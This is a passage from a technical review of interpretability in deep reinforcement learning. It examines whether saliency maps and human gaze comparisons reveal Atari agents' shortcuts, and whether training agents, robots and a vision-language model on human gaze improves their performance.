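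If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. The researchers tested this in Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. The tunnel became brighter when they shifted the wall of bricks to the right and dimmer when they shifted it to the left. Since the paddle was on the right, they then moved the ball and the paddle to the far left as well, but the bright spot still didn't follow the tunnel. The tunnel's brightness seems to have depended largely on its position on the screen.

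This is good evidence that the bright spot didn't mean "tunnel". It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the researchers measured saliency in the altered frames, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could also have learned to aim at tunnels only where its own tunnels normally appear. In one place, Atrey and colleagues appropriately claim only that the aiming hypothesis doesn't hold for all possible tunnels.

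A comparison with human gaze would probably have made the original interpretation more convincing. A player who has just opened a tunnel has good reason to look at it, and if they did, the human's and the agent's attention maps would both have marked the same gap in the wall.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the agent's maps as the player's own character. Amidar is also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result, and the score could tell an agent how far along a memorized route it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the number on the screen in four ways:

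- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They held it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They ran 50 samples of each change and looked at the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the two that made the displayed score change erratically clearly hurt its play. But the score stayed about as bright on the saliency maps as in a normal game.

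The map was right that the agent depended on the score, since altering the score changed its play. It couldn't show how the agent used it, because changes with quite different effects on play left the map nearly the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27 for the study's main saliency method, which hides whole objects. (The main text says that all but one of these correlations are insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neighbouring steps of a game are so alike that these p-values mean little anyway.)

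Comparing the maps with human gaze would have helped here. People hardly look at the score while they play, so a score that was bright on the map would have stood out as something to test. For some algorithms, Guo and colleagues cropped out the score before comparing, which would have removed this clue.

The other Amidar test examined the researchers' impression that enemies became brighter on the maps as they came closer, as they would if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. The researchers measured each enemy's distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved enemies nearer and farther away and measured again. The table gives the correlations between distance and saliency for maps made by hiding whole objects and for blur maps. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter.

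| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2 in the first column, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030, so the decimal point has presumably slipped.)

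On the object maps, there was hardly any relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness. On the blur maps, Atrey and colleagues' own figures show that closer enemies were somewhat brighter, for all five enemies and with very small p-values, although they report hardly any pattern there either. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern nearly vanished, except perhaps for enemy 1. So distance probably didn't make the enemies bright. Something that varies with distance in normal play, such as the part of the maze the player is in, would explain the figures better.

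These results bear on Guo and colleagues' "bad policy" diagnosis for Ms. Pac-Man, which also relied on a ghost being bright just before the agent died. In Amidar, an enemy's brightness had little to do with how close it was to the player, so a bright ghost near the player may not mean that the agent had registered the danger.

### Which ball the agent goes for

The Amidar experiments show that the same saliency map can occur with several kinds of play. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* looks for cases where attention does match behaviour. It totals the attention on each object over 50 labelled frames, and these totals are easier to connect to behaviour than a heat map. But someone has to list the objects in advance, so the totals miss attention to anything that isn't an object, such as an empty spot where the ball is about to arrive.

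For one experiment they built three versions of Pong:

- In the ordinary version there is one ball, and the agent gains a point for getting it past the opponent and loses one for missing it.
- The distractor version adds another ball that brings no reward or penalty.
- In the dual version the added ball does count. The agent gains a point each time it returns that ball and loses one each time it misses.

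By the end of training, agents in the distractor version attended more to the ball that counted than to the distractor. Agents in the dual version had shifted their attention to the added ball, presumably because returning a ball is easier than getting one past an opponent. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. On average, the agents mostly went for the ball they attended to more.

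Agents in the distractor version still attended somewhat to the worthless ball, and they sometimes chased it. An agent has to track both balls to tell them apart, which could explain the attention, but the chasing is harder to justify and only the trials could reveal it. A person playing this version would probably glance at the extra ball too, so comparing the agent's attention with human gaze would have been unlikely to reveal a problem.

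The trials show which ball the agents pursued, but not how they told the two apart. The balls were white and yellow, but the agents saw grey frames, in which the usual conversion gives them similar brightness (236 and 226 on a scale of 0 to 255). The opponent's paddle always followed the ball that counted in the ordinary game, so an agent could have identified the right ball by checking which one was level with the opponent. Retraining agents with the colours swapped made no difference to which ball they attended to, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Making the opponent follow the other ball would be a simple test of this explanation.

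The same study trained agents to press one of four buttons with a simulated arm, depending on the colour shown on a screen. The agents relied more on sensing the arm's position than on vision, which suggested that they had memorized where the buttons were. New agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm attended significantly more to the buttons. People usually look at a thing before they handle it, so a comparison with human gaze should have shown that the original agents attended differently. But comparing the two sets of agents shows only that moving the buttons makes vision more useful. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would test directly whether they had memorized the positions.

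### The opponent's paddle

In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) sampled 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore find the ball's height from either one. The paddle may be easier to read because it is bigger and the ball flickers.

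Delfosse and colleagues found this by reading the decision tree of an agent they had built, rather than from a saliency map. Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects instead of pixels, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and use the tree to choose an action. In one Pong frame, the tree selected the action by comparing the heights of the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

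The researchers then tested whether ordinary pixel-based agents did the same. These agents had learned normal Pong well, with an average score of 16.4 compared with 14.6 for people. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of the SCoBots. The agents also did worse in a version where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball.

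Hiding the opponent produces a picture the agents had never seen, so that test alone might show only that they react badly to strange pictures. The test with the motionless opponent is more convincing because each frame looks fairly normal, and the main thing missing is the link between the opponent's height and the ball's. The type of failure also matters, because a player who can't see the opponent may aim badly but can still return the ball, and an agent in the hidden-opponent test couldn't return it.

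New SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects scored 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as the 17.2 of SCoBots that had the full list. They could also play when the opponent was invisible. So the opponent was just a cue that happened to work in training, and the agents didn't need to watch it to play well.

Saliency maps of the pixel-based agents marked the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play Pong. Comparing the maps with human gaze would probably have supported that impression, because people watch the ball and the maps had a bright spot there. The opponent's paddle would count as extra attention, which researchers in this field usually forgive. If a third of the agent's map were on the opponent's paddle and the rest matched a person's map exactly, KL would be only −ln(2/3), or 0.41. It would be even lower if players also looked at the opponent.

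In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues came close to the answer when they guessed, from the maps of their own Pong agent, that it had overfitted to its particular opponent. Atrey and colleagues list this guess among the claims that nobody had tested.

### Easier games

The problem seen in Pong also appears in other Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on many altered games, most of them easier than the originals. They chose easier versions because people also do worse when a game gets harder, whereas difficulty can't explain a drop in score on an easier game.

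They changed the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Freeway, all the cars stand still, which makes crossing the road trivial. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts are gone. In Frostbite, the ice floes line up and stop moving. In Space Invaders, the shields are one or three pixels further to the right, which many people wouldn't notice.

The comparison with people used 15 games with one variation each. Non-experts recruited online (128 according to one passage of the paper, 134 according to another) practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The best agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms lost more.

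Several aspects of the study exaggerate this contrast. The researchers picked these variations partly because most agents did badly on them. People always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. A group that played the original game twice would have shown how much of people's improvement came from practice. But none of this explains why an agent would fail to cross a road full of parked cars, and all the algorithms' performance also dropped in a wider test of about 30 variations over 17 games.

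Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons". The Pong result supports this well, because the altered game broke one specific link and the agents failed as expected if they relied on it. For most of the other games, the results show that the agent's skill is fragile but not what it relied on, since an agent might use the right objects in normal play and still act senselessly when the picture changes.

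Object-based agents don't receive pixels, so new colours didn't hurt their performance, but most changes to gameplay still did. Unfamiliar pixels therefore can't fully explain why agents do worse in altered games. SCoBots with decision trees held up best, losing less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games.

Gaze comparisons on normal frames would have revealed very little of this. The Freeway agents that Guo and colleagues trained had increasingly human-like maps and played almost perfectly, but we can't tell from either fact what they would do if the cars stopped. Researchers could compare maps on the altered frames instead, but a gaze model trained on normal play might mispredict where people would look. Blüml and colleagues recorded people's scores but not their eye movements. Recording both would show whether people look at different things once the cars stop.

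### A coin in the wrong place

An agent can also keep all its skills but use them to get to the wrong place. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. The computer generates each level from a number, so an agent can train on too many different levels to memorize.

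Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels where going right and getting the coin always led to the same reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but usually ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

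The altered game needs a baseline, because a character running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Even then, it was unclear whether the agent was running to the right or looking for the tall wall that ends every level. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to separate these explanations, and the results favoured running to the right.

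A little variety in training largely fixes the problem. The agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins wherever they appeared in the level.

None of these studies recorded gaze, but comparing the agent's saliency map with human gaze might well have revealed this shortcut. If an agent runs right by default, no object on the screen makes it do so, so a saliency map has nothing to mark. The only clue would be that the coin, which people presumably look at, is missing from the agent's map, an omission that KL penalizes heavily. The clue would be much harder to see if the agent used the wall, because in training the coin was right next to it and a blurred patch could cover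 both.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. Comparing the agent's attention with human gaze would not have revealed this. During training, a person and the agent could both have attended to the yellow line and produced perfectly matching maps, because a map shows where attention falls but not which property of the object there matters.

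### From gaze to an altered game

The full process would be to compare the agent's attention with human gaze, form a hypothesis from the mismatch, and alter the game to test it. For Breakout, this is possible only by combining results from two studies that used different agents and saliency methods.

People mostly watch the ball and the paddle. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, QR-DQN agents had 60% of their attention on the bricks, which would give a KL divergence of about 0.92 between the human and agent attention maps if the rest of the agents' map matched the human proportions. PPO agents had 20% on the bricks, which would give only 0.22. The two groups' game scores were about equal, so the scores don't reveal this difference.

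A hypothesis in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend might be that if the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to rely on exactly how they look, so it will play poorly when their appearance changes. The gaze comparison can't confirm this, because the bricks are part of the game and a good player might use them to aim while watching the ball.

**Altered game.** The researchers changed the colour of the bricks, which changes nothing about how to play. As a control, they changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. They measured the effect as

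Δr = (r_altered − r_normal) / r_normal

where r is the average reward over ten games. An agent that falls from 400 points to 40 has a Δr of −0.9.

Recolouring the bricks brought Δr close to −1 for QR-DQN and DQN, but Δr stayed near 0 for PPO and A2C. The control changes had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. These results are consistent with the hypothesis, though they could easily have contradicted it.

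The researchers also looked for the cause in training. DQN and QR-DQN learn by repeatedly revisiting past moments stored in a replay buffer, which the researchers suspected gives certain brick patterns too much weight. They trained agents with buffers of different sizes. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the result is rough because there were only three agents for each buffer size.

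This still doesn't show what the agents used the bricks for. An agent that aims at particular bricks and one that just reacts badly to unfamiliar shades of grey would both fail when the colours change. Moving the bricks, as in the tunnel experiment, and recording where the agent sends the ball would help distinguish these two kinds of agent.

### Choosing what to test

Atrey and colleagues would still use saliency maps, which they call an exploratory tool, to suggest what to test. Guo and colleagues defend their gaze comparisons in a similar way. A comparison can help researchers pick good experiments even if it doesn't prove why an agent acts.

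Atrey and colleagues warn that researchers tend to find the objects and strategies they expect in a saliency map. Comparing the map with players' gaze has an advantage over looking at the map alone, because the gaze doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to find in the agent. Researchers can also use gaze to find good candidates for a test, such as the lives counter, which Guo and colleagues' Breakout agents depended on when the discount factor was very high.

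The defence is weaker for Atari than it sounds, because tests there are quick to run. Pong has two paddles, a ball and two scores. Hiding, recolouring and freezing each of them takes 15 experiments, and changing the console's memory adds almost nothing to the running time. Researchers could test everything without using human gaze data. A shortlist of objects to test is much more useful for a robot in a kitchen, where there are hundreds of objects and someone has to move each one by hand.

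A shortlist based on gaze also misses shortcuts in places where people look, or where researchers excuse the agent's extra attention. It would have included the score in Amidar and the bricks in Breakout, but probably not the opponent's paddle in Pong. So researchers also need to test some objects when the agent's attention to them seems normal. In Pong, they would have had to freeze the opponent even though nothing in the maps looked wrong.

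## Training agents on human gaze

Researchers can also train an agent to attend to the places where people look, which helps test whether attention affects play. Guo and colleagues found that their agents' maps became more like human gaze as the agents' scores rose, but the two could have increased together for other reasons. If human-like attention helps cause good play, training an agent on it should raise the agent's score, and by more than training it on some other pattern of attention would.

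### What a fair test needs

Most of this work uses imitation learning, which trains an agent to reproduce actions recorded from people. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the network receives a frame and learns to predict which key the player pressed. Researchers add the player's gaze to the training and compare the agent's score with that of an agent trained without it.

A higher score doesn't show that attending to the right places helped. Recorded games are scarce, so a network can easily learn their accidental details, and almost any extra constraint may reduce this (an effect called regularisation). Gaze also adds information. If a frame of Space Invaders contains 30 identical aliens and the player is looking at one, the gaze map hints at why the player moved left. A mouse click on that alien would give the same hint. Some methods also make the network larger, which can help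 by itself.

Each of these explanations needs its own control:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled gaze: each frame gets the gaze map of another frame | Whether the map has to fit the frame |
| Inverted mask: the agent attends to everything except the places people look | Whether those places are the useful ones |
| Attention learned without people | Whether focusing helps regardless of where the focus comes from |
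| The same network with a blank gaze map | Whether the gain comes from a larger network |

Training an agent on sham gaze may make it play worse than ordinary training would, because the sham forces it to attend to the wrong places. Real gaze therefore has to produce better play than both the sham and ordinary training. Krauss and Yairi included an inverted mask when they tested their masked agents, but such controls are rare in research that trains agents on gaze.

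### Gaze as an extra input

Early methods gave the agent a gaze map along with the frame. The agent in AGIL (Attention Guided Imitation Learning), by Zhang and colleagues, takes its maps from their gaze model and processes each frame along two paths. One path receives the ordinary frame. The other receives the frame multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the predicted gaze map, which dims the areas a player is less likely to look at. The network averages the results of the two paths to predict the player's action. The gaze model has to keep running while the agent plays, because no person is there to look at the screen.

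When they released Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues reported that using a gaze model in this way raised game performance by 115%. But the agent with gaze also had a second path and a second trained network. Saran, Short and colleagues later found that much of AGIL's improvement came from its extra parameters and from having gaze maps available during play.

Thammineni and colleagues added a gate that controls when the agent uses gaze. One part of their network predicts a gaze map from recent frames, and the gate determines whether the part that predicts the action receives this map along with the frame. Gating makes sense because players sometimes glance at a distractor or watch something from the corner of the eye. The researchers also tried using gaze at random moments and reported that the learned gate did better. This comparison tests whether the timing matters, but not whether the map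 has to come from people.

### Penalising neglect

Saran and colleagues wanted a method that needs no gaze data during play and doesn't enlarge the network. They first compared trained PPO agents with human gaze in six games. For each game, they scored the human gaze maps against the agent trained on that game and the agents trained on the other five. The agent trained on the same game always matched best, with a KL divergence between 1.72 (Asterix) and 3.55 (Phoenix). The margin was tiny in Phoenix, where the Ms. Pac-Man agent scored 3.59.

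They then turned this KL score into a penalty, the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL). The method collapses the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer into a single map, f, and a softmax converts f into positive values f′ that sum to one. If g is the gaze map, and leaving out the small constant ε,

CGL = Σ g_i ln(g_i / f′_i)

For behavioural cloning, training minimises a mixture of this penalty and the usual one, where π(a) is the probability the agent gives to the player's action and α sets how much gaze counts:

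L = −(1 − α) ln π(a) + α CGL

The loss is supposed to penalise only neglect, but like the KL score it also discourages extra attention. Training changes the raw value f_i according to the slope of the penalty, which is

∂CGL/∂f_i = f′_i − g_i

In the earlier Breakout example, agent A had 0.25 of its map on the bricks, where the person never looked. The slope there is 0.25, so training lowers the activity on the bricks. The slope at the ball is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40, so training raises the activity there.

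Averaged over 20 games, the gaze loss improved behavioural cloning by 95%, BCO by 343% and T-REX by 390%. BCO has to infer the player's actions from the frames, and T-REX learns a reward function from games ranked from worst to best. Saran and colleagues found that gaze helped more than a map of what was moving on the screen. A motion map also picks out a few objects, so this comparison makes it less likely that regularisation alone explains the improvement.

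An average of percentage gains can still mislead. If an agent's score rises from 10 to 60 in one game and stays at 1,000 in another, the average gain is 250%. The gains were also much smaller when another group tested the same methods on its own data.

### GABRIL

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 1,160 minutes of new recordings from 15 Atari games. They made their own recordings because behavioural cloning did badly on Atari-HEAD in preliminary tests. They suggest that the Atari-HEAD players may not have been good enough, but this is hard to reconcile with those players' high scores.

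One aim of training agents on human gaze is to reduce causal confusion, in which an agent that learns by imitation relies on a cue that correlates with the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, a network trained on video from inside the car may learn to brake when the dashboard light is on, and never learn to respond to traffic lights.

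GABRIL first builds a gaze mask for each frame. It puts a blob at the player's current gaze point and adds fainter, slightly wider blobs for gaze points from nearby frames. In the Atari version, a point three frames away gets a weight of 0.7³, or about a third. The mask includes later frames as well as earlier ones, since people often look at things just before they matter. GABRIL then scales the mask to run from 0 to 1.

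To get a comparable map from the network, the method takes the absolute values in the last convolutional layer, averages them over the layer's channels, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the frame. If m is this map, g is the gaze mask and M is the number of pixels, the gaze loss for one frame is

L_gaze = (1/M) Σ (m_i − g_i)²

Training minimises L_BC + λ L_gaze, where L_BC is the ordinary behavioural cloning loss and L_gaze explicitly penalises activity where the player didn't look. The weight λ is 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving. The trained agent doesn't need gaze data to play.

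Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the method on the normal games and on "confounded" versions, which add an indicator of the previous action to the picture. Players often repeat an action, so a network can predict the next action quite well by copying the indicator. When the network plays by itself, it may then keep repeating its previous action. The researchers trained eight agents for each game and method and tested each agent 100 times. The table gives the average improvement over behavioural cloning.

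| Method | Uses gaze | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL (gaze map as an extra channel) | Yes | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Coverage-based gaze loss | Yes | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Contrastive loss | Yes | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| GRIL (the agent also predicts gaze) | Yes | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD (gaze-dependent dropout) | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO (object dropout) | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
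| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GMD with GABRIL | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| OREO with GABRIL | Yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training. In GMD, the chance that a part is switched off depends on gaze, whereas OREO doesn't use gaze and switches off all the parts that belong to an object together. The contrastive method makes two blurred copies of each frame, one blurred where the player looked and one blurred everywhere else. It trains the network to represent the original frame more like the second copy than the first. This method uses an inverted mask for training, not as a control.

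The gains of 3.5% for AGIL and 1.4% for the coverage loss are far below the 115% and 95% in the original papers. The recordings and the set of games were different, so this isn't a strict replication, but it suggests that the early gains depended heavily on what the researchers compared gaze with.

GABRIL had the best overall results of any single method. However, Demon Attack, Seaquest and Phoenix account for about 60% of its average gain in the normal games. In three games it did slightly worse than behavioural cloning. All of these agents play some games very badly. In normal Breakout, for example, GABRIL agents averaged 8.2 points, compared with 6.8 for behavioural cloning and 440 for the people in Atari-HEAD.

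According to the paper's abstract, GABRIL's improvement in Atari is "around 179%" more than that of other baselines. This percentage compares the sizes of the improvements, so it doesn't mean that scores nearly tripled. It's unclear how the researchers calculated it. In their table, GABRIL's improvement is larger than that of GRIL, the next best method that adds a loss, by 150% in the normal games and 112% in the confounded ones.

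The driving test used 200 demonstrations (71 minutes) recorded in the CARLA simulator. Its ten tasks were chosen because they seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion, but no artificial cue was added. GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on those with new combinations of weather and lighting. The contrastive method came second. The test left out OREO because it trained too slowly. It also used only one trained model per method, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

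### Does gaze mark the features that matter?

Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue that gaze identifies the causally relevant features, and support this with a short proof. The proof assumes that a player's gaze doesn't change when only the misleading features change, and that the network's features can be worked out from the gaze map alone. If both assumptions hold, the agent will ignore misleading features. But the researchers acknowledge that players can get distracted and that an agent needs more than a gaze map contains, so the proof explains why they designed the loss this way and is not evidence about gaze.

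If the gaze loss made agents ignore the indicator, adding it should hardly affect their scores. In the published results, adding it lowers scores across the 15 games by an average of about 30% for behavioural cloning and about 22% for GABRIL. The gaze loss therefore prevents only about a quarter of the drop. In Phoenix, GABRIL agents lost slightly more than the behavioural cloning agents (47% against 43%).

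The indicator is also an easy test for gaze, because players know which key they have just pressed and have no reason to look at a display of it. The opponent's paddle in Pong would be a harder test, since players might well look at it.

These experiments had no sham-gaze control. OREO tied with GABRIL in the normal games, which shows that regularisation without gaze can do equally well there. GABRIL's 27.1% against OREO's 11.3% in the confounded games is the study's best evidence that gaze adds something, but gaze from the wrong frames might add the same benefit. If players never look at the part of the screen that contains the indicator, gaze maps shuffled within the same game would suppress the indicator just as well.

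GABRIL also worked reasonably well when only 20% of the frames had gaze data, as one would expect if a rough idea of where players look in a game is enough. The researchers tested this only in Seaquest and Demon Attack, the two games where GABRIL had its largest gains in the normal version. The GABRIL results show that training on gaze can make an imitator less dependent on one planted cue, but not that gaze marks the causally relevant features in general.

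### Robots trained on predicted gaze

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* applies a similar loss to much larger networks. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's movements. The main experiments use a model called Pi-0, which divides each image into patches, for example a grid of 16 by 16. The loss compares the attention that the instruction gives each patch, S, with the share of gaze in that patch, G:

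L = L_action + λ KL(G, S)

Most of the gaze data comes from a network that predicts where a person would look during a short video clip. The researchers average the network's gaze maps over frames before and after the current one. They also used an eye tracker to record people watching videos of the simulated robot, and adapted the network to these recordings. Robots trained with the adapted network succeeded 94.8% of the time on one set of tasks, about the same as the 95.5% without it.

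The loss changed the model's attention. The ten patches the model attended to most held 19% of the predicted gaze before the change and 51% after it. Ten random patches out of 256 would hold about 4%. The loss rewards this overlap, so the rise shows that the training worked but not that it helped the robot.

Task success rose as well. Averaged over the four LIBERO sets of simulated tasks, it went from 82.0% to 90.8%. With OpenVLA, a different model, it went from 68.5% to 74.2%, and on three tasks with a real robot it rose by 8 to 12 percentage points. The study also compared several kinds of gaze on LIBERO-Spatial, in which the robot has to pick up a bowl from various places:

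| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No gaze loss | 85.9% |
| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5% |
| Gaze predicted from single frames (DeepGaze) | 86.3% |
| Uniform map | 57.1% |

The researchers conclude from the uniform map that only structured gaze helps. But the uniform map did a lot of harm, probably because it forces the model to spread its attention over the whole picture. The result shows that spreading attention is bad, but leaves open whether a concentrated map has to come from human gaze to help. Shuffled gaze would have been a better control because it is as concentrated as real gaze.

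The DeepGaze result is more informative. DeepGaze also predicts where people look, but it raised success by only 0.4 points, so a general resemblance to human gaze isn't enough to improve success much. The video-based maps can include what happens next, such as the arm moving towards a particular bowl. They may therefore reveal the robot's target, in which case marking the target by hand might work just as well.

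Two of the ten tasks account for about five sixths of the improvement. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, and from 70.3% to 100% when it was on the wooden cabinet. Even the uniform map raised success on the first of these tasks to 70.7%, so almost any change in training may help there.

The robots performed worse when training put more weight (λ) on matching gaze. Average success on LIBERO fell from 90.8% with λ at 0.001 to 82.2% at 0.01 and 41.6% at 10. A very large λ also makes correct movements count for less in training, so the drop doesn't prove that human-like attention is harmful. In another test, the researchers kept only the area around the predicted gaze sharp, and success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. The robot evidently used information outside that area, much as the game agents with gaze masks needed more than the places people look.

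### Attention shaped by reward alone

An agent can also learn to focus without human gaze. *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated robots by reinforcement learning and gives the network a single movable blob of attention. Five numbers set the blob's position, size and tilt. The network multiplies its features by the blob, which keeps the features under it and weakens the rest.

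To teach the network where to put the blob, they search its stored frames for some that look alike to the network but come from attempts with different returns, meaning different total rewards. For each frame, they pick a similar frame with a higher return and a similar one with a lower return. If z, z₊ and z₋ are the features of these three frames after the blob has been applied, and D is the distance between two sets of features, the loss is

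L = max(0, D(z, z₊) − D(z, z₋) + margin)

The loss is zero once the frame is closer to the better outcome than to the worse one by at least the margin. Suppose the frames differ only in whether the gripper is touching the cube. If the blob is on an empty part of the table, the frames all look the same and the loss equals the margin. Moving the blob to the gripper lets the network distinguish them.

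With PPO, the blob sped up learning in five of six tasks even without this loss. Adding the loss made little difference in easy tasks and helped more in hard ones. In the best case, the PokeCube task, learning was 2.52 times as efficient as without attention, measured by steps to 50% success. In PushT, the figure was 1.17 with the blob alone and 1.87 with the loss. When the researchers added distracting objects to PushT, agents with the blob alone did worse than agents without attention, and adding the loss fixed this. Each setting had only three training runs.

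These robots learn from reward and on different tasks, so we can't tell from these numbers whether their attention is better or worse than attention trained on gaze. The results show that learning to focus can help without a human example. Lee and colleagues don't compare the blob's position with human gaze in their main results. If the two match, gaze may simply be one way of finding the useful parts of a picture, whereas a mismatch would mean that attention doesn't have to be human-like to be useful.

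### A shuffled control on visual questions

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, ran the control that the Atari and robot studies lack. They recorded the gaze of 58 people in 7,109 trials of answering questions about charts, counting objects or searching for something in a picture. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer such questions by reasoning in steps and giving the coordinates of the evidence for each step.

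A larger model wrote the training examples, and the researchers varied how it used the recorded gaze. In Gaze-All, it had to write a step for every fixation, while in Gaze-Subset it could leave fixations out. GGR (Gaze-Guided Reasoner) also let it add places where nobody had looked. In No-Gaze, it received only the picture and the question. Raw-Gaze skipped the larger model and combined the fixations with a transcript of people thinking aloud.

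The researchers blurred the coordinates in the trained model's answers into a map, then measured how much more probable people's fixations were under that map than under a uniform one. The result is in bits per fixation, where 0 means no better than uniform and 1 means twice as probable on average. The human reference is 1.97. The table shows accuracy and alignment after training on the examples, and again after reinforcement learning that used no gaze data.

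| Training examples | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after RL | Alignment after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Raw-Gaze | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Gaze-All | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Gaze-All, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Gaze-Subset | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| GGR | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Shuffling the fixations across examples taught the model to cite irrelevant places and removed almost all the alignment in Gaze-All, but lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. This difference is small partly because accuracy fell by 1.7 points in counting but rose by 1.7 in search. Gaze-All was also a poor method even with the correct fixations. Its accuracy was close to the 55.5% the model had before any of this training, so shuffling had little benefit to remove.

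GGR is a better test because it works. Shuffling the gaze lowered its accuracy from 65.3% to 63.4%, so the match between gaze and picture mattered a little. Alignment fell only to 0.68, about the level of No-Gaze, probably because the larger model was instructed to rely on the picture when the fixations conflicted with it.

The effect of gaze is easy to overestimate if GGR is compared only with the original model. GGR improved on that model by 9.8 points, but No-Gaze, the same procedure without gaze, improved on it by 8.7. Gaze therefore accounts for at most 1.1 points, and for none after reinforcement learning, when GGR and No-Gaze tied at 68.8%.

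GGR remained more aligned than No-Gaze after reinforcement learning, and its citations were better. In 74.9% of the sampled steps, GGR made a claim that the picture supported and pointed at or near the right place, compared with 70.5% for No-Gaze. Another AI model made these judgments, and two people agreed with it on 84% to 86% of a sample. Training on gaze improved where the model pointed but not how often it was right.

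The model writes the coordinates as part of its output, and Sarch and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture its internal attention. A model could cite the wrong bar in a chart and still read the right one. The shuffled result may therefore be better evidence of how loosely the citations are tied to the answers than of whether attention matters.

### Which way the cause runs

Reinforcement learning rewarded Sarch and colleagues' models mainly for correct answers, slightly for using the required format, and not at all for resembling people. It still raised alignment from 0.71 to 0.99 in No-Gaze and from 0.84 to 1.15 in GGR, but left it unchanged in Gaze-All. This suggests that learning to do a task well can make attention more human-like, which would also explain the correlation between similarity and score in Atari. However, some of the rise seems to come simply from GGR searching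 more thoroughly and so covering more of the places people look. After reinforcement learning, its points covered 60.2% of people's fixations instead of 41.9%, while the share of its points that fell near a fixation stayed at about 84%.

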